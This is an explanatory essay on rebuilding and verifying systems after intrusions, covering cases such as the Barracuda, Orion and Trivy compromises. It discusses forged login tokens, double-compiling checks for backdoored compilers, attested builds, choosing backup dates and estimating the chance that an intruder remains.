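On 19 May 2023, Barracuda identified a flaw in its appliance that screens e-mail for malware. Attackers had been exploiting the flaw since October 2022. The company sent out a patch on 20 May. On 6 June it went further than a reset and told customers to replace every affected appliance, regardless of patch level, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

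The security company Rapid7 (2023) inferred from Barracuda's advice to replace the device that the malware sat too deep for a wipe to remove the attackers. Barracuda did not confirm this. Its security chief said that the patch had fully fixed the flaw and that the company recommended replacement "out of an abundance of caution". The advice therefore doesn't prove that the malware was in the firmware.

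In August 2023, the FBI called Barracuda's patches ineffective and said it was still seeing active intrusions (*Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*). Barracuda and Mandiant, however, had seen no successful use of the flaw since the patch. Both accounts could be partly right, because closing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already come through it. But the FBI also considered affected appliances still vulnerable to the original attack, and Barracuda denied this.

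The dispute over whether the patch worked mattered mainly to owners whose appliances had not been hacked, since both sides advised replacing the hacked ones. Mandiant estimated that attackers had compromised roughly 5% of the appliances, but the FBI told customers to remove all of them, so if the patch worked, most of those removals were unnecessary.

Replacing the hardware did not necessarily end the intrusion either. Mandiant found that the attackers had anticipated the advice to replace appliances and prepared backdoors to keep access to chosen victims. Some of the new malware was meant to infect the replacement appliances. Mandiant recorded the campaign's most intense activity in early June, around the time Barracuda issued its advice.

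### Forged logins

An intruder who can forge logins doesn't need malware on any host. Many organisations let employees log in once to a company server and then use cloud services such as Microsoft 365. The server checks the employee's password and second factor, then writes a token, a short statement of who the person is, and signs it. If m is the token and k is the server's private signing key, the signature is

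s = Sign(k, m)

The cloud service holds the matching public key, K, and admits the user if

Verify(K, m, s) = true

Checking the token's signature shows that someone with the signing key k signed it, but not which machine they used or whether anyone entered a password. An intruder who has copied k can use their own computer to create a token for any user, and the cloud service will accept it. Reinstalling every host in the organisation doesn't prevent this if the cloud service still accepts signatures made with k.

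CISA reports that the Orion intruder stole some victims' token-signing certificates and used forged tokens to enter their Microsoft cloud systems, bypassing passwords and second factors. The intruder also changed or added trusted domains, which are outside login systems whose tokens the cloud service accepts. Replacing the stolen key would make the forged tokens useless, but it would not affect a domain the intruder had added, because that domain signs with a different key.

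An intruder who can log in as any administrator can create accounts and trust relationships that look legitimate, so investigators may be unable to tell the false ones from the real ones. This is why CISA called for more than new keys. On 6 January 2021, the same day it narrowed the Orion rebuild order, it advised that if login systems are totally compromised, "a full reconstitution of identity and trust services is required", as quoted in SC Media's *CISA discovers token abuse around SolarWinds hack*.

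Reconstitution means rebuilding the login servers, issuing new signing keys, and removing every trusted domain, application credential and administrator account that nobody can justify. This is laborious because almost every system in the organisation depends on these login services, and some systems will stop working when staff remove a domain, credential or account that those systems needed.

### Why staff reset the ticket key twice

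Logins within a Windows network usually depend on a different key. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, runs on servers called domain controllers. When someone logs in, a domain controller issues a ticket that lets them request access to other machines. It encrypts and signs the ticket with a key derived from the password of an account named krbtgt. Anyone with this key can forge tickets for any user.

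CISA explains that staff must reset the krbtgt account's password twice because the account keeps a history of two passwords. Domain controllers accept the previous key so that a routine change doesn't log everyone out. If an intruder has stolen the current key, it therefore still works after the first reset and stops working only after the second.

| Stage | Current key | Previous key | Do tickets forged with K1 still work? |
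|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reset | K1 | An older key | Yes |
| After the first reset | K2 | K1 | Yes |
| After the second reset | K3 | K2 | No |

Staff must wait until the first reset has reached every domain controller before doing the second. Otherwise, a controller that has not yet received K2 may still issue genuine tickets with K1, which the other controllers would reject after the second reset. The double reset also fails if the intruder still controls a domain controller and can copy K3 from it, which is one reason the order of a rebuild matters. Staff must replace a stolen cloud signing key separately.

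Compromised appliances often hold the passwords that lead to these keys. In its tests on the Ivanti appliance, CISA recovered a domain administrator's password that the appliance had saved during setup. It also searched old database backups on the device and recovered the passwords of people who had logged in earlier. In some real incidents, intruders who entered through an Ivanti appliance took over the entire Windows domain. The FBI told Barracuda's customers to replace every credential and certificate that had been on the appliance.

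### What comes back with the data

A rebuilt system needs its data and settings, but restoring them can bring the intruder back. Johansson's requirement that backups predate the break-in can be hard to meet. For a Barracuda appliance, it could rule out any settings saved in the roughly seven months before the company found the flaw.

*From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) reviews 797 sources, mostly academic work but also official guides and incident reports, on how factories recover from ransomware. It lists untrusted backups and loss of trust in identities among nine ways recovery can fail. A factory may have rebuilt its servers and still be unable to verify its operators' identities or trust its engineers' computers. The list can serve as a checklist, but Chiu did not estimate how often each failure occurs.

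Four kinds of restored data need particular care:

- **Scheduled jobs** run programs at set times, often with an administrator's rights. Staff should recreate them from a list made before the intrusion and leave out any that nobody can explain. The task that OPSSHIELD's first cPGuard update missed would have survived a reinstall if a customer had copied all the old jobs back.
- **Stored secrets** are the passwords and keys in configuration files and databases. Deleting a secret from a file doesn't cancel it. Staff have to revoke it at the service that accepts it, then issue a new one.
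- **Shared caches** hold downloaded software or other files that many machines reuse. A newly built machine may collect a tampered file from a cache that nobody rebuilt, and an intruder may find a working key there, as with the keys left in OpenAI's package cache in July 2026. Staff should empty the cache, revoke any keys in it and refill it from the original sources.
- **Configuration** includes accounts, firewall rules and lists of trusted machines. After a confirmed compromise, Cisco advises customers to treat all of a firewall's configuration as untrusted, set it up again, and regenerate every key and certificate.

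Recreating settings by hand takes longer than restoring a backup and can introduce mistakes. Organisations that keep their settings as reviewed text files in a separate system can compare the current settings with an approved version and examine only the differences. This works only if the intruder couldn't approve changes in that system.

### What to rebuild

The unit to rebuild is everything that can grant access, which is larger than the host. To find what belongs to it, an organisation can extend the credential search in CISA's eviction guidance to firmware, update servers and backups:

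1. List the hosts it intends to rebuild.
2. For each one, list whatever can change its software or settings and whatever can approve a login to it.
3. Add every item that the intruder could have reached, unless independent evidence clears it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the added items until no new ones appear.

For a single log server, the second step might identify its system firmware, its management controller, its backups, the server that installs its updates, and the domain controllers. The domain controllers then add their own management controllers and the accounts of the people who run their backups.

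Many of the things that need replacing besides the disk's contents are keys and accounts, which cost far less to replace than hardware. Firmware is more expensive to address, and few organisations could justify replacing every motherboard. The case for replacing a device or reimaging it externally is stronger if an advanced intruder had full control of it, especially if it faces the internet and its owner can't inspect its firmware. For an ordinary server with recoverable firmware, it is usually enough to restore the firmware from a protected copy and then reinstall the disk, if staff also replace the credentials and check the data they put back.

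## Whether the source of the rebuild is clean

In its first order, CISA told agencies to rebuild Orion-monitored hosts from trusted sources, which left each agency to decide which sources to trust. A rebuilt server gets its software from an installer or a stored image, and its data from a backup. The software was made with a compiler on a build server and may have passed a check by a security scanner. Tampering with any of these can put an intruder on the new server, and a mass rebuild then copies the problem to every host at once. For example, OpenAI's first rebuild in July 2026 used a cache that held a poisoned image.

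### A backdoor with no source code

A compiler translates human-readable source code into the executable file that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) shows that a compiler can put a backdoor into a program even if the source code of both is clean.

Thompson's argument starts with two harmless facts. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material its author includes. A compiler written in its own language can keep using information that its source code no longer contains. Thompson's example is the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. To add support for this symbol, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translates "\v" to 11. Every later version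 will translate the symbol correctly, although the number no longer appears in the source.

Thompson used the same effect to hide a backdoor. The altered compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a second password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source too, and add both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After one compilation, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source, and each new compiler built from it would still contain the backdoor.

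Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." For an organisation recovering from an intrusion, recompiling everything from carefully reviewed source code with the same compiler as before is therefore not enough.

### Diverse double-compiling

There is a way to check a compiler without writing one's own. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code S. The check needs a second, independent compiler, T, and has three steps:

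1. Compile S with T. The result, B1, is a new version of the suspect compiler.
2. Compile S again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, bit by bit.

In symbols:

B1 = compile(S, T)

B2 = compile(S, B1)

If A is honest, B2 = A.

B1 will not match A, because two compilers almost never produce the same machine code from the same source. But B1 and an uncompromised A should behave the same way, since both are translations of S. Wheeler compares this to using two compilers on a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The resulting files will differ, but both will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler and its output is an executable file, so B1 and an uncompromised A should produce identical files when they compile S.

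If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the match fails. The backdoor is not in S, and T has no reason to add it, so neither B1 nor B2 has it. (These steps assume that A was compiled from S by an earlier copy of itself. If an older version of the compiler produced A, step 1 uses that older version's source.)

The simpler check of having a compiler compile its own source code and comparing the result with the original can't expose a backdoored compiler that adds the backdoor again. Wheeler still recommends doing this first, since it shows whether the tester has the right source and settings. The check often fails because organisations did not record how they built their software.

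Diverse double-compiling assumes that the comparison program, T and the machine T runs on contain nothing that would affect this particular test. It also assumes that T can compile S and interprets the language as S requires, and that the compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that, under these assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source. The source could still be harmful, so someone has to read it.

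A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is false. In the largest trial, Wheeler tested GCC, a widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as T, and at first the files did not match. One cause was a folder name that ended up in the results. Another, which took a long time to find, was that GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it as documented. Once Wheeler corrected the process, the files matched exactly. Anyone who gets a mismatch after an intrusion should therefore stop using the compiler until they can explain the mismatch, but the mismatch alone does not prove an attack.

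One objection is that independently written programs are less independent than they look. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in an experiment that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler answers that their result concerns accidental mistakes. A backdoor that reproduces itself takes clever, deliberate programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by chance. An attacker could plant it in both, but would have to know which second compiler the tester would use, and that compiler might be one that nobody outside the organisation has seen.

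T is better used as an occasional check than as the compiler for everything. It may be slow or lack features, and if everyone relied on it, attackers would target it instead. Using it only as a check forces them to subvert two compilers.

Wheeler expected few organisations to do this themselves and suggested that trusted bodies test important compilers and publish the fingerprints of those that pass. Relying on those bodies is sensible for most organisations recovering from a compromised monitoring tool, because an attacker could tamper with the compiler but would find the machine that runs it an easier target.

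### The Orion build server

Malware on SolarWinds' build server replaced one of Orion's source files with an altered version while the compiler was running, then put the original back. The attack changed neither the compiler nor the code that SolarWinds' developers stored and reviewed. The company signed the product after the build, so the tampered update carried a genuine signature.

SolarWinds later redesigned its build process. It now builds each release several times in parallel, in environments that exist only for that build, and the results must match before release. An intruder who controls one environment will produce a file that differs from the others.

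How much the comparison helps depends on how separate the build environments are. If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of subverting each of three systems, the chance of subverting all three is 0.1%. If one administrator's account controls all three, the chance is still 10%. Malicious code in the shared source or in a compiler that all three use will also produce three identical bad files. Customers have to trust SolarWinds' report of the comparison because they don't have the source code to repeat it.

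### Reproducible and attested builds

Outsiders can repeat the comparison if the source is available and the build is reproducible. A customer, or someone the customer trusts, rebuilds the program with the same tools and settings and compares its hash with that of the vendor's release. If outsiders had been able to check Orion this way, a rebuild from the clean source would have exposed the tampered update.

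Many programs, however, are not reproducible. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists some of the reasons: compilers insert the build time, programs that do several tasks at once finish them in varying order, and linkers (which join compiled parts) record folder names. One such component can prevent a match for the whole product.

Attested builds do not require a match. Kettle, a tool from Confidential.ai, runs each build in a new virtual machine that the processor isolates from its host. Kettle fetches the requested version of the source, checks the other packages the program needs against a list of expected hashes, and runs the build. It then writes a record of the source, packages, tools and finished files. The processor signs a report containing the hash of that record and a measurement of the software that started the virtual machine.

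A customer's software makes three checks:

1. The signature comes from a genuine processor, and the measurement belongs to an approved version of Kettle.
2. The hash of the build record matches the one in the signed report.
3. The hash of the downloaded program matches the one in the build record.

These checks take far less work than a rebuild. They would catch a fake update placed in a vendor's storage, as in the cPGuard attack, because the third check would fail. But each method still requires the customer to trust something.

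| What the customer has to trust | Ordinary signed release | Reproducible build | Attested build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's build server and signing key | Yes | No | No |
| Whoever repeats the build | Nobody does | Yes, unless the customer does it | Nobody does |
| The processor's maker and its keys | Not for this purpose | Not for this purpose | Yes |
| The compiler | Yes | Yes, if everyone uses the same one | Yes |
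| The source code and the packages it uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kettle records which compiler it used, but it would not detect one with Thompson's backdoor. Arko and Asad also exclude physical attacks on the processor. This leaves a gap, because the company that runs a build often owns the machine and could use an attack like TEE.fail. The project's build scripts also run in the same virtual machine as the part of Kettle that records the build, so a malicious package that runs code during the build might be able to interfere with the record. A sandbox between the two is planned but did not exist in April 2026.

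Attested builds also depend on reproducible ones. A customer has to know what measurement a genuine copy of Kettle should give, and can work it out independently only because Kettle is reproducible. Reproducible builds therefore suit the small tools that check everything else, while attested builds suit large products that would be hard to make reproducible.

Open-source projects have made the most progress with reproducible builds. Debian, a free version of Linux, has made most of its packages reproducible, but many commercial products still aren't. Attested builds are newer. Automata Network described a system for Amazon's cloud in 2024, a research group published a more general design in 2025, and Kettle followed in 2026. An industry specification called SLSA grades the evidence that vendors supply about their builds. Its first level requires only a record, which can be unsigned and is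 easy to forge. The third requires isolated builds and signing keys that the build's own scripts can't access. A customer planning for a rebuild should ask which level a vendor meets, because a vendor that says it provides build records may meet only the first.

### The Trivy and Checkmarx scanners

Many organisations scan images for known flaws before installing anything from them. In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security. Aqua Security gives its account of the incident in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

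In late February, the attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal a powerful access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds on GitHub, so organisations that requested an old, familiar version by its label received a malicious one instead.

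The genuine scan still ran, so users saw the results they expected while the malware collected passwords and keys from their build systems. On 22 March the attackers returned again, published two more malicious versions, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua had twice believed it had contained the intrusion.

The period of exposure also depends on where a customer got the software. Aqua says it contained the attack of 19 March at 20:38 UTC, but it lists the malicious program as available until 21:42 and the altered GitHub component until 05:40 the next morning. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a longer period for Docker's own download service, from 19 March until early 23 March. The affected images included the one labelled "latest", which many automated systems request by default. A customer who checked only Aqua's times could wrongly conclude that an image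 downloaded on 20 March was safe.

The same campaign also affected components that another security company, Checkmarx, publishes for builds on GitHub, according to Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026). One of these components runs a scanner called KICS. In its account, Aqua tells organisations that use this component to check their systems in the same way as Trivy's users. Aqua describes KICS as its own product, but it belongs to Checkmarx. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations' cloud software environments.

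The European Commission, one of the victims, received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts and used it to create another key for an existing user. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later, and on 25 March the Commission disabled both keys.

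By then the attackers had copied data belonging to the service that hosts the EU's public websites. The data related to as many as 71 of its clients, including at least 29 EU bodies other than the Commission. A criminal group published about 340 gigabytes of it on 28 March, including names, e-mail addresses and some messages from the public. The stolen key could also have given access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that it had been used to do so. The attackers did not alter any websites.

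A scanner's approval is therefore reliable only if the scanner is, and a compromised scanner that runs where an organisation keeps its keys can do as much damage as a compromised monitoring agent. During a rebuild, staff can run the scanner on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and has no internet access. They can also request software by the hash of its exact contents instead of by a version label. Aqua now recommends this for the GitHub component, because nobody can point an existing hash at different code. Using a hash would not have helped someone who chose version 0.69.4 and recorded the hash of the malicious file.

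An attested build might not have helped much either. The attackers released version 0.69.4 through Trivy's own automated process, so the build record would probably have been accurate. To detect the attack, a customer would have had to notice that no maintainer had approved the code named in the record. Aqua did not offer such records for all its releases at the time, but promised after the attack to do so.

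Waiting before installing new versions would have protected most Trivy users, since Aqua discovered the malicious release within hours. Aqua's commercial products appear to have escaped partly because they use an older copy of Trivy, which goes through a separate review. The company also builds them on separate systems. But waiting a week would not have protected Orion's customers, whose tampered update went unnoticed for about eight months. Waiting also leaves known flaws open. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security fixes quickly and let other updates wait.

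### Attacks on backup software

Backups are the one source that an organisation can't download again, which makes them a target for attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes a ransomware operator who systematically went after victims' backups before encrypting their systems. In 2026 attackers also used backup products to break in.

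Businesses and IT firms use AhsayCBS to manage backups, often for many clients. Two flaws in it became public on 4 October 2026, and attackers were exploiting them three days later, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn business backup servers into crypto mines* (2026). The flaws let attackers run programs with the highest Windows privileges. By 8 October, Huntress knew of at least five targeted organisations.

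The first advice on fixing the AhsayCBS flaws was wrong. Huntress' *Threat Actors Exploit Critical AhsayCBS Flaws to Drop Webshells and XMRig Cryptominer* recommended updating to version 10.3.4, but SC Media's *Critical vulnerabilities in AhsayCBS exploited for webshells and crypto miners* reported that this version was also vulnerable. Ahsay then confirmed that its patch had failed and issued an emergency hotfix, according to eSecurity Planet's *Ahsay Confirms Failed Patch for Two Exploited Backup Flaws* (2026). Owners who updated and cleaned their servers in the first few days may therefore have left them open to the same attack.

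The attackers used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, but with such privileges they could also have changed or deleted backups. They also left hidden backdoors. A follow-up, Huntress' *Inside an AhsayCBS Intrusion*, describes more backdoors, a second mining program and a remote-control implant. Huntress advises anyone who finds traces of the attack to reimage the whole server from a trusted backup. This advice is awkward for AhsayCBS because the server that needs the backup is the one that stores the backups. Its owner needs a copy that the server could not have changed, or a new installation from another source.

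Even checking the source may not reveal a problem. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes PC backup software, for only five to ten minutes at a time, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). Researchers who checked the same addresses after the first alert found only clean files. AOMEI also found no evidence of a breach in its first review, although by then the researchers had caught the servers delivering a malicious version.

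The program verified the checksum (a hash used to detect changes) of each package it downloaded. But the expected value came from the same servers as the packages, so the attackers supplied one that matched their own package. A hash is useful only if it reaches the customer by a route the attacker doesn't control. Staff should also keep the installer they checked and use that copy for every machine, since a second download from the same address may be a different file.

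### Choosing a backup date

Restoring from the newest backup loses the least work, but that backup is the most likely to contain the intruder's changes. Darktrace (2026) investigated a January 2026 ransomware attack on a healthcare organisation and found that the attackers had probably got in three months earlier, in mid-October. An organisation in that position that kept backups for only 30 days would have had none from before the intrusion.

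A tampered update gives investigators a firm earliest date for the intrusion, as it did for Orion's customers, but a stolen password may give them none. Early estimates of when an intrusion began also tend to be revised to an earlier date. Aqua's intrusion at first looked like an isolated event on 19 March but turned out to have begun in late February, so a copy of its build system from 10 March would have been made during the intrusion.

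Old backups can help investigators date the intrusion. Suppose an organisation has 64 daily backups, and the newest contains a file that the intruder is known to have left. Investigators open the backups on a separate machine and check one in the middle. If the file is there, they search the older half in the same way, and if not, the newer half. Six checks are enough to find the first backup with the file, provided the intruder never removed it and nobody has altered the backups. But this gives only the latest date by which the intruder had arrived, because they may have been inside for weeks before leaving the file.

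When some uncertainty remains, the choice comes down to cost. For a backup that is t days old, the expected cost is

d × t + P(t) × L

Here d is the cost of each day's lost work, P(t) is the probability that the intruder had already arrived when the organisation made the backup, and L is the cost of restoring an infected system. Suppose L is $500,000 and investigators estimate the probabilities in the second column below.

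| Age of backup | Chance that it contains the intruder | Expected cost if a day's lost work costs $2,000 | Expected cost if it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | $360,000 | $306,000 |
| 60 days | 30% | $270,000 | $162,000 |
| 90 days | 10% | $230,000 | $68,000 |
| 120 days | 4% | $260,000 | $44,000 |
| 180 days | 1% | $365,000 | $41,000 |

If each day the restore goes back costs $2,000, the 90-day backup is the best choice, even though it has a 10% chance of bringing the intruder back. At $200 a day, it is worth going back 180 days. The probabilities are estimates, but the comparison shows that making old backups cheaper to use lets an organisation restore from one that is less likely to bring the intruder back.

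Staff can restore programs and data from different dates. Programs and system settings change slowly and are the most likely places for a backdoor, so staff can take them from a very old backup or, better, reinstall them from a source they have checked. Customer records and documents change daily and are easier to inspect. Staff can copy those from a recent backup, leaving out anything that can run as a program, and have the data's owners certify the recent changes, as in Johansson's procedure. The organisation then loses a few months of changes to its settings but keeps its business records from that period. If it has no backup from before the earliest possible intrusion, this approach is also the safest option left, because only the data has to come from a doubtful copy.

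## How much evidence is enough to return a system to service

Rebuilding a system from a carefully checked source may not remove the intruder. Someone still has to decide whether to return the system to service, as OpenAI did on 7 July 2026. Advocates of rebuilding, repair and measurement disagree about that decision largely because they accept different kinds of evidence as proof.

Advocates of rebuilding want proof that staff rebuilt every host. Advocates of repair want independent records and a search that finds no further signs of compromise, and advocates of measurement want an attestation that matches the expected values.

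An organisation can combine this evidence to estimate the probability that a host is still compromised. The quality of the rebuild determines the initial probability, and each later check that finds nothing lowers it.

### What a silent check is worth

Suppose a rebuilt host has a probability p of still carrying the intruder, and a check would catch a share d of such intruders. If the check finds nothing, the probability falls to

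p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

This assumes that the check raises no false alarms, though a few would hardly change the result. If p is 10% and the check catches 80% of cases, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. If a second, independent check also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.4%. A lack of alerts from the compromised monitor leaves the probability at 10%, because d may be zero.

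Now suppose an organisation has rebuilt 2,000 hosts and each has a 10% chance of carrying the intruder, so that about 200 do.

| Checks on the 2,000 hosts | Infected hosts missed | Chance that a host which passed is infected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the compromised monitor | 200 | 10% |
| One independent check | 40 | 2.2% |
| Two independent checks | 8 | 0.4% |
| Two checks that share a weakness | 22 | 1.2% |

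A 2.2% risk of infection may be acceptable for one server, but across 1,840 hosts it means about 40 infected ones, which is not acceptable on a network where one foothold is enough to let the intruder back in. Staff should not reconnect the 1,840 hosts that passed a single check, because the same check would have found about 160 other hosts infected, showing that the rebuild had failed. They would need to find out why before trying again.

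If the check finds nothing on any of the 2,000 hosts, the 10% estimate may have been far too high, or the check may not work. Hosts built from the same image may be either all infected or all clean. If the check can't recognise the malware in that image, running it 2,000 times is no better than running it once, and there is still a 2.2% chance that every host is infected.

The last row of the table assumes that half of each check's misses have a common cause, so both miss the same 10% of intruders. Together the checks then miss about 11% of intruders instead of 4%. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could not bring the probability below 1.1%. Reinstalling from a vendor's release and then attesting against the vendor's own reference values has this problem, as in the Orion case. A second check that uses different evidence, such as network traffic, is better than another scanner that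 reads the same files.

### How often intruders come back

The 10% in these examples is an assumption, and little data exists to replace it. Chiu lists reinfection during recovery among the problems that public evidence barely covers.

The closest measurement concerns websites. The 2016 study *Remedying Web Hijacking* used Google's records of 760,935 website hijackings. About 12% of recently cleaned sites were compromised again within 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Solutions for the hijacked websites problem*. The researchers said this showed how hard it is to find the root cause of a breach rather than deal with its side effects.

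Owners in the study who thought their site was clean could ask Google to check it again. On the first attempt, 86% of sites passed in one of Google's two detection systems and 78% passed in the other, so 14% and 22% of these owners, respectively, were mistaken. Most of the sites were small, so a professional recovery team would probably do better, but it may also face a more capable intruder.

Figures for company networks are higher but harder to interpret. According to Security Intelligence's *Nearly half of organizations targeted again within a year*, Mandiant found that 49% of monitoring customers who had cleaned up a large attack had another incident within a year, involving the same group or one with similar motives. Mandiant's 2013 figure was 38%. FireEye (2018), then Mandiant's owner, reported that attackers had targeted 56% of victims again. The rate was 91% in the Asia-Pacific region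 and less than half elsewhere. The overall figure later rose to 64%, measured over 19 months, according to Help Net Security's *If an organization has been breached, it’s more likely to be targeted*. But targeting includes failed attempts, and even a successful second attack may be a new break-in rather than a failure to remove the old intruder.

Ransomware surveys have the same problem. A Barracuda survey found that 31% of victims were hit more than once in a year (ITdaily's *Nearly one in three organizations faces a ransomware attack again*). Among organisations that paid a ransom, 78% were attacked again in a survey by the security company Cybereason, according to Claims Journal (2024), and 83% in CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* (2025). More than half of the repeat attacks in the Cybereason survey came from a different attacker. All three companies sell protection against ransomware.

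In 2025, attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, according to its *M-Trends 2026* report. These cases often involve one criminal group passing its access to another, so they don't measure failed recoveries, but they do show that a minor foothold can quickly become a serious one. The median time before such a handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, SecurityWeek reports.

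Organisations therefore have to estimate p themselves, and the conclusion depends heavily on that estimate. A clean result from a check that catches 80% of cases lowers a 1% probability to 0.2%, but a 50% probability only to about 17%.

### The order of rebuilding

A rebuilt system can be reinfected by any system that controls it, so staff should start with the systems that control the others:

1. **Administrators' workstations.** Staff type their most powerful passwords here. If a workstation is infected, the intruder gets every new password as soon as someone uses it.
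2. **Identity services.** These servers approve logins to everything else, including the monitoring server.
3. **The monitoring stack.** It can send commands to every host, and staff need it to watch the hosts as they return.
4. **The watched hosts.** Each gets a new agent that takes instructions only from the rebuilt server.

In the reverse order, the first clean host would connect to a monitoring server that the intruder might still control.

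Chiu calls for an "identity-clean room" before a factory restores its production systems. It consists of validated administrator accounts, new credentials, trusted workstations and controlled routes into the network. If the factory can't trust its logins, it may have to delay production even when the production software is working.

*Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (NIST SP 800-184; Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) similarly advises that staff should restore trust in infrastructure before applications, and says that identity servers often have to come back before files and e-mail. Its list of things an intruder can use to keep access includes "an authorized management tool with installed agents", which describes most monitoring stacks.

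In CISA's eviction plan for the Orion networks, agencies rebuild the implicated hosts before they set up dedicated workstations for administrators. The risk is limited because the network is normally cut off from the internet at the time, and agencies change most passwords after the new workstations are ready. An organisation that stays online during its rebuild should set up the workstations first.

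### A second monitor from another supplier

A rebuilt monitoring server still runs the same vendor's software, which may contain undiscovered flaws or a backdoor. An organisation can reduce its dependence on that vendor by also running another supplier's monitor during the transition. If the two products are independent, an intruder has to evade both. A separate detection service exposed the N-central attack, although N-central's own vendor supplied that service.

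The main objection to a second agent with administrator rights on every host is that it gives intruders another tool to take over. The two agents may also miss the same things if both rely on the operating system's records. A network traffic monitor avoids most of these problems because it needs no rights on the hosts. It detects less of what happens inside each host, and encryption hides much of the traffic's content, but it can still show which hosts are communicating.

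Like an attestation verifier, the second monitor needs its own administrator accounts. It also needs its own log store.

### Testing the new monitor

When a monitor has raised no alerts, the network may be clean or the monitor may be broken. Staff can learn more by giving the monitor something to detect.

**Planted test events** are harmless actions that should trigger an alert, such as creating an administrator account and then deleting it. Staff carry them out on randomly chosen hosts and count the alerts. If the monitor detects 14 out of 14, it probably catches at least 80% of such events, because a monitor that caught fewer would have less than a 5% chance of detecting all 14 (0.8^14 is about 0.044). The result applies only to events like those tested. An intruder who controls the monitor could also allow alerts for obvious tests and suppress all others, so people outside the monitoring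 team should choose the tests and keep the schedule off the monitored network.

**Decoy credentials** are passwords or keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Staff leave them where an intruder would look, such as on the monitoring server, and give them no useful rights. Any attempt to use one is a warning, whatever malware the intruder has. Recently replaced passwords can serve the same purpose, and CISA tells agencies to watch for failed logins after changing network device credentials. Many of these will come from forgotten programs that still use the old password, so someone has to trace each one. The identity service should send these warnings directly to staff, because a compromised monitoring stack could suppress them.

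Comparing the monitor's records with network records can reveal gaps in coverage. If a host appears in the network's traffic but not in the monitor's list, its agent is missing or has stopped reporting. Staff can also match individual connections across the two sets of records, though a mismatch may come from a faulty setting rather than an intruder.

**An observation period** gives any remaining intruder time to do something noticeable. Its length should depend on the kind of intruder. Mandiant found that the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, but 122 days for espionage. If an intruder is equally likely to be discovered on any day, and the probability of infection starts at 10%, those medians give the following results.

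| Days without an alert | Chance that an intruder remains, if median discovery takes 14 days | If it takes 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| 60 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| 180 | Under 0.01% | 3.8% |

Two weeks with no sign of an intruder are therefore almost no evidence that a spy has gone. The model is crude because staff watch more closely after an intrusion and may find the intruder sooner, while an intruder who knows this may do nothing for months. Mandiant's medians also leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. Few organisations can keep their systems offline for half a year, so most of the observation has to happen after they reconnect.

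### Official criteria and who signs off

CISA's eviction guidance, AR21-134A, allows some observation after reconnection. Before the eviction phase ends, agencies must confirm that they have completed every task on every relevant system and account, and that any machine still awaiting treatment is off the network. They also check for missing security patches and add monitoring for their cloud systems and the most powerful cloud accounts.

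Phase 3, which CISA calls post-eviction, then has five main parts:

1. Staff report to senior leaders what they have done, what remains to be done and how much risk they think is left.
2. The agency reconnects to the internet once its leaders have enough confidence in the work.
3. Over the next 60 days, it establishes a baseline of normal administrator activity and tightens control of those accounts, for example by making extra rights expire.
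4. It reports its actions, any unfinished tasks and the remaining risk to CISA.
5. It keeps watching closely, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience" in returning to victims.

According to CISA, comparing activity with what administrators normally do is often the only way to notice an intruder who uses a genuine account.

CISA is right to leave the decision to senior leaders, since they are accountable for both the outage and any second breach. But it doesn't say how confident they need to be, and most of its checklist covers completed work rather than evidence that the intruder is gone. Much of that evidence comes only after the network is back online, from monitoring that the affected agency has just rebuilt or extended.

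Bartock and colleagues recommend starting recovery only once investigators have "high confidence" that they understand how the intruder keeps access, or that the intruder doesn't intend to stay. Investigators should also know what the intruder wants, or have an expert confirm that the aim isn't apparent. An organisation whose only records passed through the compromised tool may never meet these conditions. Their guide makes an exception for emergencies such as extortion deadlines, when staff may have to act on incomplete information.

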